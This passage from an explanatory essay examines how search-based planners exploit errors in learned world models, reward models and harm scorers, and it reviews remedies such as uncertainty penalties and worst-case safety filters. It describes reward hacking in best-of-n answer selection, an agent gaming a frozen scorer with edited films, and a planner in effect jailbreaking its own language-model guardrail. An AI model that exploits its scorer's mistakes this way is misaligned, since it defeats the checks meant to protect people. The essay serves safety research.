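|---|---|---|---|---|
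| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% | 76% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% | 79% |
| Two rooms | 80% | 77% | 7% | 81% |

On the wall task, the success rate peaked after 11 rounds and fell to 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner had found good plans and then replaced them with worse ones that had lower predicted costs. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

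Tian and colleagues traced the wall failures to an error in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The model therefore underestimated the effect of each action, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the data and retraining raised success to 82%. The model's overall error had looked normal before the correction, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

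The model's predicted cost barely distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked. It scored 0.51 on the wall task and 0.55 on the cube task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success on the wall task to 52% but lowered it on the other two tasks.

Planning again after acting helped a lot. On the wall task, the standard planner solved 88% of problems by its second plan, partly because the normal settings stop each search after 10 rounds. This is reassuring when a robot can reverse its mistake, such as by backing away from a wall, but not when it has already hurt someone, such as by spilling hot tea on them.

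These tests measured failed tasks and had no guardrail cost, but a guardrail would rely on the same predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent will go through the door, a harm function that penalises collisions with the wall will not penalise the plan.

### Answers that fooled a reward model

Language models show the same effect when a learned reward model picks the best of many answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. Each question had a known correct answer, so the researchers could check the reward model's choices.

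| Test | Best accuracy with any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Choosing from more answers gives the reward model more chances to overrate a wrong one, even though it should also make a right one easier to find. On the reasoning test, these errors eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. The models are old and small, and with a better reward model, accuracy would probably peak at a larger number of answers or fall less.

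One remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues provide a method for finding it, but the method needs examples with known true scores. For a guardrail, these would be reliable judgments of harm for the kinds of plan the search finds.

### Byrnes's argument about a frozen scorer

In his 2023 critique of LeCun's paper, Byrnes predicted this sort of failure for the intrinsic cost. LeCun doesn't explain how to compute terms such as human pain, so Byrnes guessed that people would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers would then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

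Byrnes first objects that the ratings may not capture what people want. An agent could strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, so that they feel no pain and constantly praise the agent. The scorer might rate this very highly even if it applied the questions perfectly, because the questions are flawed.

The second objection is that the frozen scorer will have to judge situations unlike any in its training data. A network can err on unfamiliar inputs, and because the agent searches for inputs with good scores, it will tend to find those errors. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a good score from watching films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and discovers that certain strange textures raise the score even further. Because the scorer is frozen, those textures continue to raise the score.

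LeCun's trainable critic has a similar problem. A capable agent could consider plans very different from anything the critic was trained on. If the critic wrongly gives one of them a low cost, the search favours it.

In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes imagines a resourceful person paid to get high scores from a language model judge, and expects that with years to practise they would develop a very good jailbreak. Some planners already use a language model to score predicted events, so a planner with enough freedom could in effect jailbreak its own guardrail, even if the user's request was innocent.

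The experiments support the central step in the argument, which is that search finds errors in learned models and scorers. They do not show how bad the results would be in the very capable agents that concern Byrnes. A coffee robot that can only move an arm has far fewer ways to make its scorer err than an agent that can edit films or invent technology.

### Would a different scorer help?

One reader replied to Byrnes that the cost module in LeCun's design takes the world model's internal states as input instead of raw images. This makes the film example less convincing, because odd textures might disappear when the perception module compresses the image. Byrnes accepted that using internal states might reduce the scorer's problem but saw no reason why doing so would remove it.

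Byrnes also saw new difficulties. A list of numbers is harder for people to rate than a video, and the numbers may also reflect how the agent is thinking about the scene. If the world model keeps learning, the meaning of those numbers can change while the scorer stays frozen. Another commenter suggested updating the world model very slowly, perhaps only between versions of the agent, so people could keep up with the changes.

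Tian and colleagues' results suggest that internal states offer little protection, because their planners found the errors in such states. On the wall task, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A scorer would have received a prediction that looked familiar and successful, even though the plan would fail.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a 2023 reply to Byrnes, proposes larger changes to LeCun's design. One is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much of a plan's cost normally comes from social motives and how much from self-interested ones, such as saving power. If the situation is unfamiliar or self-interested motives play an unusually large part, the controller makes the agent reconsider the plan at a higher level. The critic also gets extra components that check whether a plan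 meets human standards of ethics, science and reasoning.

The controller would be more useful against bad weights than against bad estimates. It can detect when self-interest has outweighed a known harm, but if the scorer misses a harm, the plan may look normal. With the extra judges, the planner would have more scorers to satisfy, which helps if they make different mistakes. According to the proposal, the controller could fail and the approach needs a great deal of new science. Byrnes objected that the proposal was too vague to turn into code.

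### Penalties for uncertainty

A designer can also add a cost for plans whose predictions seem unreliable, often by training several networks for the same job and penalising plans on which they disagree. If the errors were independent, requiring each push in the earlier example to score under the limit of 0.1 on two scorers instead of one would cut the chance that any of the 1,000 passes from 98% to about 1.5%.

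However, networks with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, which raised success from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% from correcting the data. If all five had learned from the same faulty positions, they would have agreed on the wrong answer.

Disagreement can also fall as a prediction gets worse. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a popular type of world model on four simulated movement tasks, using disagreement among five extra networks to measure uncertainty. When a 50-step prediction began in an unfamiliar state, the networks disagreed at first but soon agreed about as much as in familiar states. Meanwhile, the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones, and the predicted rewards were too high. The model seemed to pull its predictions towards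 familiar states. The study tested only this type of model, which differs from the kind LeCun favours.

Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the consistency check in the table, compares a plan's actions with its predicted results. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and works out the total movement between them. If the plan's actions give a different movement, the check raises the plan's cost. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests and improved all seven planners that often lost good plans, though for two of them the gain could have been chance. It did not clearly help the other six and may have harmed some of them. The success rate of one fell from 67% to 52%.

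The check is part of the total cost, so the planner also searches for plans that score well on it. When the researchers doubled the search to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on the wall task, although it rose slightly on the cube task. The longer search may have begun to find plans that exploited errors in the check as well.

Such a penalty needs a weight, just as a guardrail cost does. Tian and colleagues rescale the weight in every round to match the spread of predicted costs, so multiplying the task cost by ten would also multiply the penalty by ten. A designer could use the same rescaling to keep urgent goals from outweighing a guardrail. But the rescaling also divides by the spread of the penalty, so one extremely harmful plan in the batch would reduce the weight on all the others.

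Yu and colleagues use a different measure of uncertainty. They train a second network to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The imitation is poor on unusual answers, so they subtract the size of its error from the reward. With 512 answers, accuracy on the school mathematics test rose from 71.5% to 81.1%, and on the reasoning test from 1.7% to 11.0%. The reward model was so poor on the reasoning test that ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer did even better, at 22.1%.

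Byrnes is wary of such penalties because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can't easily learn new things or do research. That limitation may be acceptable in a kitchen robot, but it would matter much more for the scientific work that people hope advanced agents will do.

### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious planner assumes the worst harm that is plausible given its uncertainty. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on this principle. At each step, the filter compares the world model's predicted state with the state the robot observes. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be. It then searches the states within that range for the one with the worst safety score, and hands control to a safer policy if the score is too low.

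In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier filter, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a prediction as unsafe when it differs across several networks. The networks all kept predicting the same wrong speed until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected that the car was moving further than predicted and steered it away in time.

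The researchers also compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the filters received delayed camera images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three. In simulated tests with a different task, its extra caution meant that the arm broke fewer things but more often stopped without finishing. The older filter had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it often left the arm stuck.

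The new filter can react only after a prediction has started to go wrong. That is soon enough for a car that slides gradually, but too late when the first sign of a mistake is an injury. Cao and Bansal note that their method does not guarantee safety. Their theorem limits how often prediction errors exceed the expected range, but the planner's choices might still lead to errors at the moments when they do the most harm.

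*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee in theory. It considers a set of hypotheses about the world, one of which is true. If nobody knows which one is true, the safe course is to rely on the hypothesis that predicts the most harm from an action.

In the mathematical version, an agent gives each theory a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every moment is no higher than the highest estimate from the theories the agent keeps.

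Because this guarantee covers all actions at once, it still holds however many actions the planner compares. That is a major advantage over a bound that holds only for typical plans, such as JEPA-Shield's. But the guarantee requires the agent to start with the true theory on its list and calculate the probabilities exactly. In practice a neural network would have to approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing an agent from finding loopholes in that estimate as an open problem.

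In their experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a small α, the guardrail kept many theories and blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were common.

### Goals that lead to the scorer's mistakes

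A user's goal can make both failures worse at once. Suppose the user makes the coffee twice as important. With accurate estimates, the robot still waits, because pushing would lower the task cost by 4 but raise the guardrail cost by 5. With the noisy scorer, the robot pushes if any harm estimate is below 0.4, where previously the estimate had to be below 0.2. If it considers ten ways of pushing, the chance that it pushes rises from 21% to about 95%.

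A goal can also take the planner into situations where the scorer estimates harm poorly. Suppose a user asks the robot to fetch a cup from someone in a mascot costume. If the scorer doesn't recognise that there is a person in the costume, it rates every way of snatching the cup as harmless, and a hard limit on harm allows them all. The user might have chosen the goal for that reason or might just want the cup. A ceiling on the task cost makes no difference, because there is no estimated harm to weigh against it.

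This resembles mismatched generalization in language models, because the robot can plan around a person in costume but its scorer has not learned to protect them. An attacker usually has to find such a gap in a chatbot, but a planner can find one by itself while pursuing an ordinary goal. Better search makes this more likely unless the scorer and world model also improve.

Engineers can add people in costumes to the scorer's training data and install a new version. The planner then uses the new scorer in its search, but the new scorer has its own errors. To find these errors before users do, engineers would have to test the scorer on the plans that the search selects, as well as on a random sample of kitchens.
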